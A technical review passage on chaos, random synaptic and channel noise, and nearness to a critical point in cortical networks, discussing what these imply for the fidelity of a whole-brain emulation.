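A leaky integrate-and-fire model neuron fires the instant its voltage reaches a threshold. In a real neuron, the spike takes a little time to build, as each sodium channel that opens helps to open others. Small differences in voltage grow during this time, because the voltage rises faster in a neuron where it is already slightly higher.

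The theta neuron is a standard model that includes the upswing of a spike. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, calculated the full Lyapunov spectrum for balanced networks of theta neurons and found ordinary, extensive chaos with positive exponents. Neurons close to starting a spike tended to be the most sensitive to disturbance. The chaos also came from the pattern of connections, since neither isolated theta neurons nor fully connected networks of them are chaotic. Adding excitatory neurons to an inhibitory network made the chaos stronger.

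The networks lost about one bit of information per neuron with every spike (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Earlier experiments estimated that spikes in sensory cortex carry a similar amount of information about the outside world. If real cortex resembled these networks, precisely timed spike patterns could not preserve information about a stimulus for long after the first response to it.

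The balanced state is thus chaotic in one popular neuron model but not in another. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) connects the two with a model in which one parameter, the rapidness r, sets how sharply a spike starts. Near a neuron's resting voltage, differences shrink at a rate of 1/τ, where τ is the membrane time constant. Near the threshold, they grow at a rate of r/τ. With r = 1 the model is the theta neuron, and with a very large r it behaves much like the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

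Sharper spikes at first make a network more chaotic, because each neuron becomes more unstable near its threshold. The largest Lyapunov exponent rises roughly in proportion to r, then peaks and falls. A neuron with a sharp spike spends so little time in the upswing that another cell's spike rarely arrives during it, and beyond the peak this outweighs the added instability. The network enters a regime that Engelken and colleagues call *sparse chaos*, in which long stretches of nearly stable activity alternate with short bursts of intense instability. A burst occurs when a spike reaches a neuron in mid-upswing, and it involves only a few neurons.

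With even sharper spikes, the largest exponent falls to zero and flux tubes appear. Larger networks need sharper spikes for this to happen, and the necessary rapidness doubles when the number of neurons quadruples. Networks with strong enough excitation never become stable, however sharp their spikes.

The largest exponent alone does not distinguish the two kinds of chaos. Engelken and colleagues compared networks with r = 1.33 and r = 31.6, which had similar largest exponents and so, by the formula, similar prediction horizons. In the first network, many neurons contributed to the instability almost continuously, while in the second, the instability was rare and confined to a few cells at a time.

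Throughout these changes, the usual statistics of the spikes stayed almthe same. The neurons had the same spread of firing rates, equally irregular spikes, and equally weak correlations between pairs. Yet the entropy rate fell steadily to zero as the spikes got sharper. The dimension of the attractor, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the network's activity varies once it has settled down, fell by orders of magnitude. A common method of estimating this dimension from pairwise correlations did not detect the fall and gave far too high a figure.

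A model can therefore match a brain's firing rates, irregularity and pairwise correlations and still have the wrong dynamics. It might damp a disturbance that the brain would amplify, or the reverse. Matching the full statistics of the brain's activity should rule this out, because the chaotic and stable networks differ in the joint activity of many neurons, but researchers can't measure the probabilities of whole-network patterns. A more practical check would be to disturb both systems in the same way, such as by adding a spike, and compare how quickly each departs from its undisturbed course.

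A modeller could also easily get the sharpness of a spike wrong without noticing. Standard theta neurons have r = 1, but Engelken and colleagues converted published fits to recordings from mouse and rat pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and obtained values between 10.5 and 22.6. A model with r = 1 could still reproduce the cells' firing rates, so checking those rates would not reveal the error.

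To test whether the results depended on random wiring, Engelken and colleagues used anatomical data to build a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons in four layers and about 285 million synapses. The largest exponent again rose with r, peaked at about r = 10, and then fell. The fitted values of r all lie beyond that peak, and Engelken and colleagues propose that many cortical circuits operate in sparse chaos. At the lower end of the fitted range, the largest exponent is still close to its maximum, so small differences would still grow quickly there.

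The evidence that real cortex works this way is indirect. The fits describe single cells, and the column model has instant synapses and no random noise. Variable activity in the cortex also has explanations other than chaos. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) explains patterns of variability in sensory areas with stable dynamics, in which activity keeps returning to a single state set by the stimulus.

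### Adding a spike to living cortex

In a living cortex, experimenters can measure the first step in the growth of a small difference by finding out how many other spikes one extra spike causes. They can't return the cortex to an earlier state and rerun it with one spike changed, as they can with a simulation. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports a measurement of the spikes caused by one extra spike in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that processes touch from the whiskers.

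Researchers sealed fine glass pipettes onto individual neurons to record the voltage inside each cell. From these recordings, they estimated that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They scaled this figure up from single cells because nobody could have recorded from all of those neurons at once. In a second experiment, they recorded from inside one neuron and from the surrounding tissue at the same time, and found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network.

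If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be 784 after two steps and almost 22,000 after three. Cortical activity does not grow this way, presumably because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which prevent other spikes. The total number of spikes can then stay nearly constant while more and more of them differ from those that would otherwise have occurred, as in the networks where Monteforte and Wolf suppressed a spike.

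London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. That is sizeable, because the threshold for a spike is roughly 13 to 30 millivolts above the resting voltage in the fits that Engelken and colleagues collected. London and colleagues argued that a brain this noisy could compute reliably in one of two ways. It could use a *rate code*, which carries information in how many spikes neurons fire over a period rather than in their exact timing. Or groups of neurons could fire together in volleys strong enough to override the noise. Such volleys would produce large, fast jumps in voltage, which were very rare in the recordings, so London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code.

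If that is right, the exact spikes matter less than a purely dynamical description would suggest. But the evidence for amplification is stronger than the evidence for a rate code throughout the cortex, and spike timing can evidently be precise in at least one cortical layer during one kind of behaviour. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the barrel cortex of mice that were actively touching an object with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within brief, millisecond-scale windows after the start of a touch. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would if the neurons fired at random at a given average rate, and often as little as is theoretically possible. They point out that variation in an animal's behaviour can look like noise in its neurons, so the irreducible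 noise is easy to overestimate.

Results on the influence of single neurons have also been mixed. According to *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing*, a study of the visual cortex of mice, some earlier experiments suggest that dozens of neurons must fire together to affect an animal's behaviour, while others suggest that one is enough. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) review several of the second kind in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*. In one, experimenters made a single neuron in a rat's barrel cortex fire about 14 spikes, and the rat could detect this in about 5% of trials. In another, stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex set off small rhythmic whisker movements.

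Knauer and Stüttgen also stimulated 17 neurons, one at a time, in two anaesthetised rats and recorded 630 nearby units (sets of spikes that each appear to come from one neuron). Fifty units changed their firing rate significantly, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Thirty of the fifty slowed down, and the average rate over all 630 units fell by 0.05 spikes per second. These results are preliminary, and the calculation treats the 630 units as independent although they came from only two animals. London and colleagues had found a rise in the average rate, but they triggered single spikes, whereas Knauer and Stüttgen triggered bursts. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, by contrast, stimulating one neuron in the visual cortex of awake mice raised the firing of about 15% of recorded neighbours.

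The disagreement over whether neighbours fire more or less on average has little bearing on chaos, because spike patterns can diverge while the average stays the same. These experiments don't show whether the changes keep multiplying after the first step. London and colleagues relied on theory for that part of their argument, and nobody has followed a single added spike through a living cortex long enough to measure a Lyapunov exponent.

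### Reliable moments in chaotic networks

The prediction horizon describes how two copies of a network diverge after starting in nearly the same state. A brain also receives constant sensory input, which can make the copies converge again if both receive the same input. Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown (2012) studied this in *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive*, using a network of 1,000 theta neurons, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory. Each neuron received its own irregular external signal. Lajoie and colleagues ran the network repeatedly with the same signals but started it from a different random state each time.

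When the signals were weak, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative. The network's starting state soon stopped affecting its activity, and every spike came at the same time in every run. With stronger signals, the exponent became positive and the runs no longer converged. Many spikes then came at different times in different runs, but many others still came at the same time in every run.

These reliable moments are possible because only a few neurons contribute much to the instability at any one time, and which neurons do so keeps changing. When two runs are compared, some neuron is nearly always about as far from its counterpart in the other run as it can be. But each neuron regularly comes very close to its counterpart, and any spike it fires then is reliable. The share of Lyapunov exponents that were positive predicted average spike reliability better than the size of the largest exponent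 did. Two chaotic networks with the same prediction horizon can therefore differ in how often their spikes agree between runs.

A strong enough signal would make any neuron fire reliably, so Lajoie and colleagues tested whether the outside signal alone explained the reliable spikes. They gave a single test neuron the same signal as a neuron in the network, but replaced the spikes it would have received from other neurons. With random spikes and signals of moderate strength, the test neuron was about twice as unreliable as the neurons in the network. With real spikes mixed from different runs, it was about one and a half times as unreliable. The network's own activity, although chaotic, was therefore helping to keep the spikes reliable. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues found a similar mixture of chaos and brief reliability in a much more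 detailed model of rat cortex that also included random noise.

The precise responses that Hires and colleagues recorded after each touch are consistent with this, since a touch is a sudden input that is nearly the same each time. Real cortex probably gets less of this stabilizing input than the simulated neurons, each of which received its own outside signal. Many cortical neurons are several synapses from the senses and are driven mostly by other cortical neurons. When someone lies awake in a dark, quiet room, trying to decide whether to keep a promise, their brain gets very little outside input that could make two copies of it converge again.

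## Random noise in neurons and synapses

Two copies of a chaotic brain diverge if they start in slightly different states. They would also diverge from identical states, because chance events inside neurons and synapses keep disturbing them. These events come from body heat, which keeps molecules jostling one another. The jostling affects when an ion channel opens and whether a synapse passes on a spike.

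The randomness averages out when many molecules act together. If each of 10,000 channels has a 10% chance of being open, about 1,000 will be open at any moment, give or take 30, a fluctuation of 3%. With only 100 channels, about 10 will be open, give or take 3, a fluctuation of 30%. Thin axons and synapses are so small that a few molecules can determine what happens in them.

### Ion channels and thermal motion

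Ion channels open and close at random, with odds that depend on the voltage across the membrane. The resulting fluctuations in current, called channel noise, make a neuron's voltage vary even when it receives no input, and occasionally trigger a spike. Simulations suggest that in axons thinner than about 0.3 micrometres, a single sodium channel opening at random can trigger one. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (O'Donnell and van Rossum, 2014) presented a way to calculate the voltage noise from any set of channel models, and noted that theorists disagreed about which type of channel contributes most.

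Heat also agitates charged atoms, which adds voltage noise directly. This noise is about a thousand times weaker than channel noise, and modellers usually ignore it.

Some types of neuron repeat their spike times more precisely than others. *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* (Russo, Stanley and Najafi, 2025) analysed recordings from 1,851 mouse and human cortical neurons in brain tissue kept alive in a dish. Experimenters had blocked the synapses with drugs and injected the same fluctuating current into each neuron two to eight times, so variation in its response came mostly from the neuron itself. Inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin were the most precise, and excitatory neurons were less so. Human neurons were less precise than mouse neurons, perhaps because they are larger, so a human emulation that used noise settings from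 mice might fire too precisely.

### Unreliable synapses

A synapse stores neurotransmitter in vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane that each hold roughly 2,000 molecules. When a spike arrives, calcium flows in and may cause a vesicle to release its contents, but often none does and the signal fails to cross. Vesicles also sometimes release late, or when no spike has arrived. The effect of a release also varies, because vesicles differ in their contents and the receptors on the other side respond at random.

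*Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) reports that the probability that a spike triggers neurotransmitter release at a synapse in the brain ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and that experiments in living animals point to the low end. If ten spikes arrive at ten synapses with a release probability of 0.5, an average of five get through, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the probability is 0.1, an average of one gets through, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so the noise is nearly as large as the signal.

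Synapses between the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the rat cortex have a release probability of about 50% in brain slices but an estimated 10% in the living animal, according to Nolte and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from calcium. Release depends on roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration outside the cell, so a reduction of one third can weaken a synapse by up to 80%, as *Calcium-Sensing Receptor* explains. Experimenters often bathe slices in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre, while Nolte and colleagues' model of the cortex behaved most like living tissue at 1.25. Under the fourth-power rule, that difference would reduce a release probability of 50% to 0.5 × (1.25/2)⁴, or about 8%.

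The same correction would not work for every synapse. *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses* reports that some synapses onto inhibitory neurons already transmit at close to full strength at 2 millimoles. On the curve fitted to those measurements, the same drop in calcium weakens them by only about a third. Scaling down every synapse by the same factor would therefore upset the balance between excitation and inhibition.

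Noise also varies between areas of the cortex. Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate*, compared connections between layer 5 pyramidal neurons in slices from two areas of the mouse brain. The release probability at each release site was similar, 0.50 in the prefrontal cortex and 0.66 in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. But a prefrontal connection had only about two release sites, against eight in the somatosensory cortex. If each of N sites releases with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is

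F = (1 − p)^N.

In the recordings, about 16% of spikes failed to cross a typical prefrontal connection, and almost none failed in the somatosensory cortex. The delay before transmission also varied more than twice as much in the prefrontal cortex. If p were 0.1, as it may be in the living brain, the formula would give failure rates of about 80% with two sites and 43% with eight.

In *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* (2012), Kuriscak, Marsalek and colleagues compared several sources of noise in a detailed model of one neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They repeatedly gave the neuron the same incoming spikes, switched on different kinds of noise, and measured how much the timing of its own spikes varied.

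| Source of noise | Variation in spike times (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Ion channels opening at random | 0.02 to 0.15 milliseconds |
| Vesicles varying in their effect | 0.03 to 0.6 milliseconds |
| Vesicles releasing or failing to release | 1 to 7 milliseconds, 2.5 on average |

Channel noise may matter more in some neurons than this ranking suggests. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* attributes to channel noise about half of the precision that the neurons studied lost under noisy conditions.

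### Restarting a simulated piece of cortex

Nolte and colleagues studied how noise and chaos combine in a model of a small block of somatosensory cortex from two-week-old rats. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme to simulate rodent brains in fine detail, developed the model. It has 31,346 neurons, joined by about 8 million connections that contain about 36 million synapses. Every synapse can fail at random or release neurotransmitter spontaneously. 1,137 inhibitory neurons have randomly opening potassium channels, and every neuron receives a steady current with a very weak noisy component.

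Nolte and colleagues saved 40 complete states of the model and resumed it twice from each, using different random numbers. Both runs in a pair began with the same voltage in each neuron. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference between their voltages had passed half of its final value, which is the difference between two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, no statistically detectable trace of the shared start remained. The runs diverged about equally fast when the researchers enlarged the circuit sevenfold or changed the balance of excitation and inhibition.

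Spike timing varied much more between runs than the number of spikes did. For most neurons, the count over one second varied less between runs than it would have if the neuron had fired at random at the same average rate.

Nolte and colleagues then separated the effect of noise from the effect of chaos. They fixed the random numbers so that each synapse used the same sequence in both runs, and added one spike to one neuron in one of the runs. The runs still diverged, though more slowly, and ended up nearly as far apart as before. Even a tiny pulse of current eventually had this effect, although by itself it shifted the spikes of only about 100 neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 milliseconds. This test had a flaw, because an added spike uses up a random number at each synapse it reaches and so changes what happens to later spikes, but a version whose synapses had no randomness gave similar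 results.

Next, Nolte and colleagues left the noise on but replayed the spikes recorded in one run to every neuron as fixed input, so that a change in one neuron could not spread to others. The voltages still diverged quickly but stayed closer together than in the connected network. With the same fixed input but no noise, an extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance. The full divergence therefore needs both noise, which keeps creating small differences, and the network, which amplifies them.

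Synapses were the main source of the noise. The network diverged almost as fast with synaptic failures alone as with every noise source switched on. It diverged much more slowly with only channel noise or only the noisy current. Nolte and colleagues calculated that an additional noise source would have to change the voltage in the cell body by about 1 millivolt to speed up the divergence. Their evidence on channel noise is weaker, since fewer than 4% of the model's neurons had randomly opening channels. They acknowledge that channel noise in long axons could shift spikes by several milliseconds.

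Sensory input made some of the activity repeatable. Signals from a rat's whiskers reach the cortex through a relay called the thalamus. In every run, Nolte and colleagues supplied the model's 310 thalamic fibres with the same spikes, recorded from anaesthetised rats during whisker movements. During the stimulus, the average correlation between a neuron's voltages in two independent runs varied between about 0.1 and 0.4, higher than without a stimulus. A small group of neurons fired with nearly perfect reliability, at the same moments to within milliseconds in each of 30 runs.

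The thalamus could not have made the responses reliable alone, because it supplies only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 and even fewer in layers 5 and 6. When Nolte and colleagues combined the thalamic input with replayed spontaneous activity from the cortex, only neurons near the thalamic synapses became more reliable. In the intact network, cortical neurons spread the reliable response to one another. Noise and chaos still acted during the stimulus, however. When two runs were resumed from the same state partway through the stimulus, they lost the extra similarity from that shared state as quickly as runs without a stimulus did, and were then only as similar as any two runs with that input.

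### A standard that the original brain fails

If real cortex behaves like this model, a brain restarted from the same state would fire different spikes within a fraction of a second, because its state does not determine the outcome of later chance events. If each of the human brain's 170 trillion synapses received one spike every ten seconds, chance would affect 17 trillion signals per second.

Random noise would make even the original brain fail a test of trajectory fidelity if it were run twice from the same state and the runs were compared. During spontaneous activity in Nolte and colleagues' model, the closest match between spikes that noise allows falls within about half a second to the level of agreement between unrelated runs. Sensory input allows a closer match for some neurons while it lasts.

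Modellers have to reproduce the probabilities of chance events rather than each outcome. If the probability that a synapse releases neurotransmitter is wrong, the error affects every run of the simulation because that probability is a model parameter.

### Replacing the noise with generated numbers

A pseudorandom number generator is an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers determined entirely by a starting number, the seed. Nolte and colleagues gave every synapse two generators, one for release after a spike and one for spontaneous release, for a total of about 73 million generators. Changing the seeds produced different runs that were equally valid predictions of the model.

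Such a generator must first produce the right amount of noise. Noise turns a neuron's all-or-nothing response into a graded one. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1, and its input averages 0.9. Without noise, it never fires. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the input exceeds the threshold 16% of the time, and with 0.2, 31% of the time. If the input averages 1.1 instead, it always exceeds the threshold without noise, but does so only 84% or 69% of the time with those two amounts.

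Rusakov and colleagues point out that theories of cortical networks suggest a neuron's average input is usually below its firing threshold. Removing synaptic noise would therefore make many neurons fire less, unless irregular activity elsewhere in the network compensated.

A modeller can also match the average strength of every synapse but get the amount of noise wrong. If the average effect of a spike stays the same, the variance of that effect is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the release probability. This ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.1. If an emulation used a value of 0.5 measured in brain slices, but the value in the living brain was 0.1, it would have only a ninth of the correct variance from release failures.

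The odds that a synapse releases a vesicle also depend on its recent activity. Each release leaves fewer vesicles ready for the next spike, and the supply recovers over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Modellers often replace random release with its average, so that a synapse that releases a vesicle half the time becomes one that always releases half a vesicle. In *Short Term Synaptic Depression Imposes a Frequency Dependent Filter*, Rosenbaum, Rubin and Doiron (2012) found that a synapse with random release suppresses information carried by slow changes in its input more than information carried by fast changes, while the averaged version transmits both equally well. The difference remained even with large numbers of synaptic contacts.

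Replacing random synapses with averaged ones does little harm in some neurons. *Clique of Functional Hubs Orchestrates Population Bursts in Developmentally Regulated Neural Networks* cites earlier simulations in which both kinds of synapse led to essentially the same behaviour in neurons whose average input was above the firing threshold. When the average input was below the threshold, the results matched only at low frequencies.

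Channel noise can matter in the same way. Stellate cells in the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, fire spikes in clusters. *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing through Activity-Dependent Modulation* reports that a model without random channels reproduces many of these cells' properties when their voltage is well below the threshold, but only a model with random channels reproduces their distinctive behaviour near the threshold. Mittal and Narayanan (2022), in *Heterogeneous stochastic bifurcations explain intrinsic oscillatory patterns in entorhinal cortical stellate cells*, likewise found that noise stabilises the cells' voltage rhythms, which collapse after the slightest disturbance in models without noise.

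The third requirement is that noise in different neurons has the right correlations. *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues, 2017) describes artificial networks that use noise to move among many patterns of activity, visiting each with a set frequency. One network was meant to produce handwritten digits, with even digits appearing twice as often as odd ones. When each unit had its own random number generator, the frequencies were close to their targets.

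Jordan and colleagues then made the units share their noise. In one test, each of 100 units received input from 200 sources chosen from a pool of 222, so any two units had about 180 sources in common. This made the frequencies substantially wrong, even after long runs. The researchers removed most of the error by replacing the random sources with a network that had no randomness, in which inhibitory feedback cancelled the shared fluctuations. A network of a few hundred units could supply noise to thousands of others.

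Nobody has shown that the brain uses noise in this way. If it does, noise that is wrongly correlated between neurons could change how often an emulation makes each choice, even if the noise in each neuron looks correct. The emulation might, for example, lose its temper more often than the original person did.

Modellers often feed random spikes into neurons to stand in for missing parts of the brain, but this external noise can make a model less accurate. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* reports that leaving it out was crucial for matching recordings. An earlier model included a lot of it, which masked how voltage fluctuations change with what the animal sees.

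A good pseudorandom generator should be enough to simulate the noise if it gives each event the right probability, adjusts that probability for recent activity, and matches any correlations between events. In *Stochasticity from function* (2018), small groups of spiking networks without any randomness learned to perform probabilistic calculations by using one another's activity as noise. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's view that an emulation is very unlikely to need true randomness, although some critics think no algorithm can reproduce biological indeterminacy.

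### Testing the model against living tissue

The strongest evidence that noise and chaos combine in this way comes from a simulation by Nolte and colleagues, which differs from a real adult cortex in several respects. An algorithm predicted its wiring from anatomical data, and the probabilities it uses for vesicle release in living tissue are estimates. In most runs, a synapse could also release only one vesicle at a time. If real synapses often release several, they may be less noisy than the simulated ones.

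Bornschein and colleagues later measured release probabilities in mouse slices near the 50% that Nolte and colleagues cite for rats. This supports that figure but doesn't test the estimate of 10% for living animals. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, published in 2026, describes a small model in which chaos alone made neurons fire less irregularly than they do in living cortex. The standard deviation of the intervals between a neuron's spikes was about 0.27 times their average, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 in living cortex. This suggests that random noise contributes to the irregularity, although the balanced networks described earlier can fire very irregularly without noise.

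Real networks may have a more orderly response to small disturbances than the model does. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that when experimenters stimulated single neurons in awake mice, the pattern of the surrounding response revealed which neuron they had stimulated. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* cites recordings from turtle and human cortex in which a single spike triggered a reliable sequence of others. In circuits like these, some effects of an extra spike are repeatable even if the rest of the activity diverges.

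A director who filmed the Blue Brain Project for ten years raises a broader objection in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had asked the director how anyone would know whether a simulated pattern of activity was right or wrong. A researcher at the project later said that nobody can know what kind of variability is right.

Experimenters can estimate a single synapse's release probability by stimulating it a hundred times and counting the failures. Engineers emulating a whole human brain would instead have to infer trillions of release probabilities from dead tissue, with no recordings of the same synapses in the living person to check them against.

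## Nearness to a critical point and errors in connection strength

Engineers who inferred trillions of synapse strengths from dead tissue would get many of them wrong, but errors in random directions would largely cancel. If a neuron had 10,000 equally strong synapses and each estimate were off by about 30%, the neuron's total input would be off by only about 0.3%. An error that makes every synapse too strong would not cancel, and engineers could easily introduce one, for instance by using release probabilities from brain slices bathed in too much calcium. The damage from a shared error depends on how close the brain is to a critical point, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows without limit.

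### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, m, is the average number of further spikes that each spike directly triggers. If m is below 1, the network is subcritical and a burst of activity fades. If m is above 1, the network is supercritical and activity grows until something stops it. At the critical point, m is exactly 1. According to the criticality hypothesis, which Beggs (2022) defends in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, brains operate near this point because networks process information best there. Signals fade too soon in a subcritical network and swamp one another in a supercritical one.

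London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike causes about 28 others. The branching ratio can still be close to 1 because it is a net figure, and inhibition prevents spikes elsewhere.

If one extra spike triggers m spikes on average, those trigger m² more, and so on. When m is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, including the first spike, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

After k steps, a share m^k of the original disturbance remains. It falls to about 37% (1/e) after a time

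τ = −Δt/ln m,

where Δt is the time a spike takes to trigger the next one. This memory time measures how long the network's total activity still reflects a past input. The table uses steps of 4 milliseconds. Its last column gives the percentage by which all connections would have to be too strong for m to reach 1.

| Branching ratio m | Average cascade | Memory time | Error that brings m to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
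| 0.72 | 3.6 spikes | 12 ms | 39% |
| 0.90 | 10 spikes | 38 ms | 11% |
| 0.98 | 50 spikes | about 200 ms | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 spikes | about 400 ms | 1% |
| 0.998 | 500 spikes | 2 seconds | 0.2% |

This boundary is different from the edge of chaos, where the Lyapunov exponent passes through zero, though people often confuse the two. The branching ratio measures how the amount of activity changes, while the Lyapunov exponent measures how the difference between two copies of a network changes. The amount of activity can stay nearly constant while the spike patterns diverge, as in Monteforte and Wolf's simulations. Conversely, if activity grows until every neuron fires at every step, the two copies end up with identical activity.

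The brain may have boundaries other than the one between low and high activity. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported on recordings from anaesthetised rats in which the critical point lay between synchronised and largely incoherent firing.

### What a 3% error does

Suppose that a network receives h spikes from outside at each step. Its activity A settles where the spikes it triggers and the spikes it receives add up to the same activity again, so A = mA + h, which gives

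A = h/(1 − m).

If the branching ratio m is 0.98, the network is 50 times as active as its input alone would make it. If an emulation's connections are all 1% too strong, its m is 0.98 × 1.01 = 0.9898, and its activity and memory time both nearly double. If the connections are 3% too strong, m is 1.0094. Activity then grows by about 0.9% every 4 milliseconds, so it doubles in 0.3 seconds and increases tenfold in one second. If the connections are 3% too weak, the effect is less dramatic but still harmful. The emulation has only 40% of the normal activity, and its memory time falls from 200 milliseconds to 79.

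Nearness to a critical point makes an emulation sensitive to errors in its parameters, whereas chaos magnifies errors in its state. An emulation with slightly wrong connection strengths would lack statistical fidelity from the start, because it would always be too active or too quiet and would retain each input for too long or too briefly.

The calculation probably exaggerates how far activity would grow, because it keeps m fixed. When activity rises in a real cortex, inhibitory neurons also fire more, synapses run short of vesicles, and more neurons are still recovering from a recent spike. All of these lower m, so activity would level off, perhaps in a seizure or only at a higher rate than normal.

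The margin for error also depends on the wiring pattern. Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga (2013), in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, simulated networks of 2,000 simple excitatory neurons and strengthened the connections until activity jumped to its maximum. Networks in which neurons with many inputs had few outputs withstood stronger connections than networks without this pattern, but could respond just as sensitively when the researchers stimulated a few neurons. A model with randomly generated wiring would probably miss this pattern, which an accurate connectome would include.

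### How close the cortex is to the critical point

The first experimental evidence came from John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz in 2003. As *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* recounts, they placed pieces of rat cortex on an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes and recorded the combined electrical activity near each one. Some of the tissue had grown in culture and was active by itself. The rest was freshly sliced and stayed inactive until the researchers added drugs.

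The activity came in bursts separated by silence, which neuroscientists call neuronal avalanches. The probability of an avalanche of size s was roughly proportional to s^(−3/2), so an avalanche that reached 50 electrodes was about 32 times rarer than one that reached five. This relationship is a power law, which means that avalanches have no typical size. If they did, very large ones would be far rarer. Theory predicts the exponent −3/2 for a network with m = 1, and Beggs and Plenz also found that each active electrode was followed, on average, by about one more. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* cites later reports of avalanches in living rats and monkeys and in recordings from outside the human skull.

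Estimating the branching ratio m from individual neurons is harder, because electrodes record only a few of them and miss most of the spikes that any one spike triggers. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* (Wilting and Priesemann, 2019) reports a simulated network of 10,000 neurons with a true branching ratio of 0.98, for which the usual method gave 0.21 from 50 neurons and 0.002 from one.

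Wilting and Priesemann's method measures how well the recorded activity at one moment predicts the activity k steps later. In a branching network, the strength of this relationship is b × m^k. Recording only some of the neurons lowers b but does not change how quickly the strength falls as k increases, so m can be estimated from that rate. They applied the method to spikes from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task, the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and the hippocampus of foraging rats. Their estimates of m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. They calculated that one added spike would lead to between 20 and 1,000 further spikes, depending on the recording.

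Wilting and Priesemann concluded that the cortex is slightly subcritical, and that it stays there because keeping m a little below 1 makes seizures unlikely while leaving the cortex sensitive to small inputs. They could easily distinguish their recordings from simulations with m = 0.9999. But the relationship faded as their simple model predicted in only 14 of 21 recordings, and in most of the monkey and rat recordings, neurons were less correlated with one another than the model predicted.

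The 2% margin also assumes that a spike takes 4 milliseconds to trigger the next one. The recordings determine the memory time, but calculating m from it requires choosing this step length. With a memory time of 200 milliseconds, a step of 2 milliseconds gives m = 0.99 and a margin of 1%, while a step of 8 milliseconds gives m = 0.96 and a margin of 4%. Some circuits have a much larger margin. Wilting and Priesemann cite an experiment on awake mice in which activity in layer 4 of the visual cortex decayed with a time constant of about 12 milliseconds once input from the thalamus stopped. With a 4-millisecond step, that gives m = 0.72, so the circuit would stay subcritical even if all its connections were a third too strong.

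### Power laws without a critical point

Power laws alone are weak evidence of criticality. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that many systems seem to follow one over a narrow range of sizes but not over a wider range. Researchers therefore began to check whether several power laws fit together. If the probability of an avalanche of size s is proportional to s^(−α_s), the probability of one that lasts a time T is proportional to T^(−α_T), and the average size of avalanches with that duration is proportional to T^γ, then a critical network should satisfy

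(α_T − 1)/(α_s − 1) = γ.

For example, if α_s = 1.5 and α_T = 2, γ should be 2. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen called this relation between the exponents the only true signature of criticality known so far.

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe disagree in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015). Beggs describes their counterexample, a model of unconnected neurons that all respond to the same simple random process. When the researchers counted only activity above a threshold, the model produced both the power laws and the exponent relation. Its branching ratio is zero because no neuron triggers any other. If the cortex worked this way, a small error in connection strength would not be especially harmful.

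Beggs replies that such a model does not process information and lacks the long-term correlations found in living networks. That makes it a poor description of the cortex, but the exponent relation still does not prove criticality.

*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) offers an alternative in which the neurons do interact. Spikes use up resources, such as energy and vesicles, that recover much more slowly than neurons fire. The remaining supply therefore depends on recent activity, and it can link the activity of distant neurons. In a simulation the paper cites, avalanches followed power laws across a range of time constants for the resources, from about 25 to 82 times that of the neural activity. It would be surprising for the power laws to survive this threefold change if they existed only near a single critical point. This result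 doesn't show whether the network would tolerate changes in connection strength equally well.

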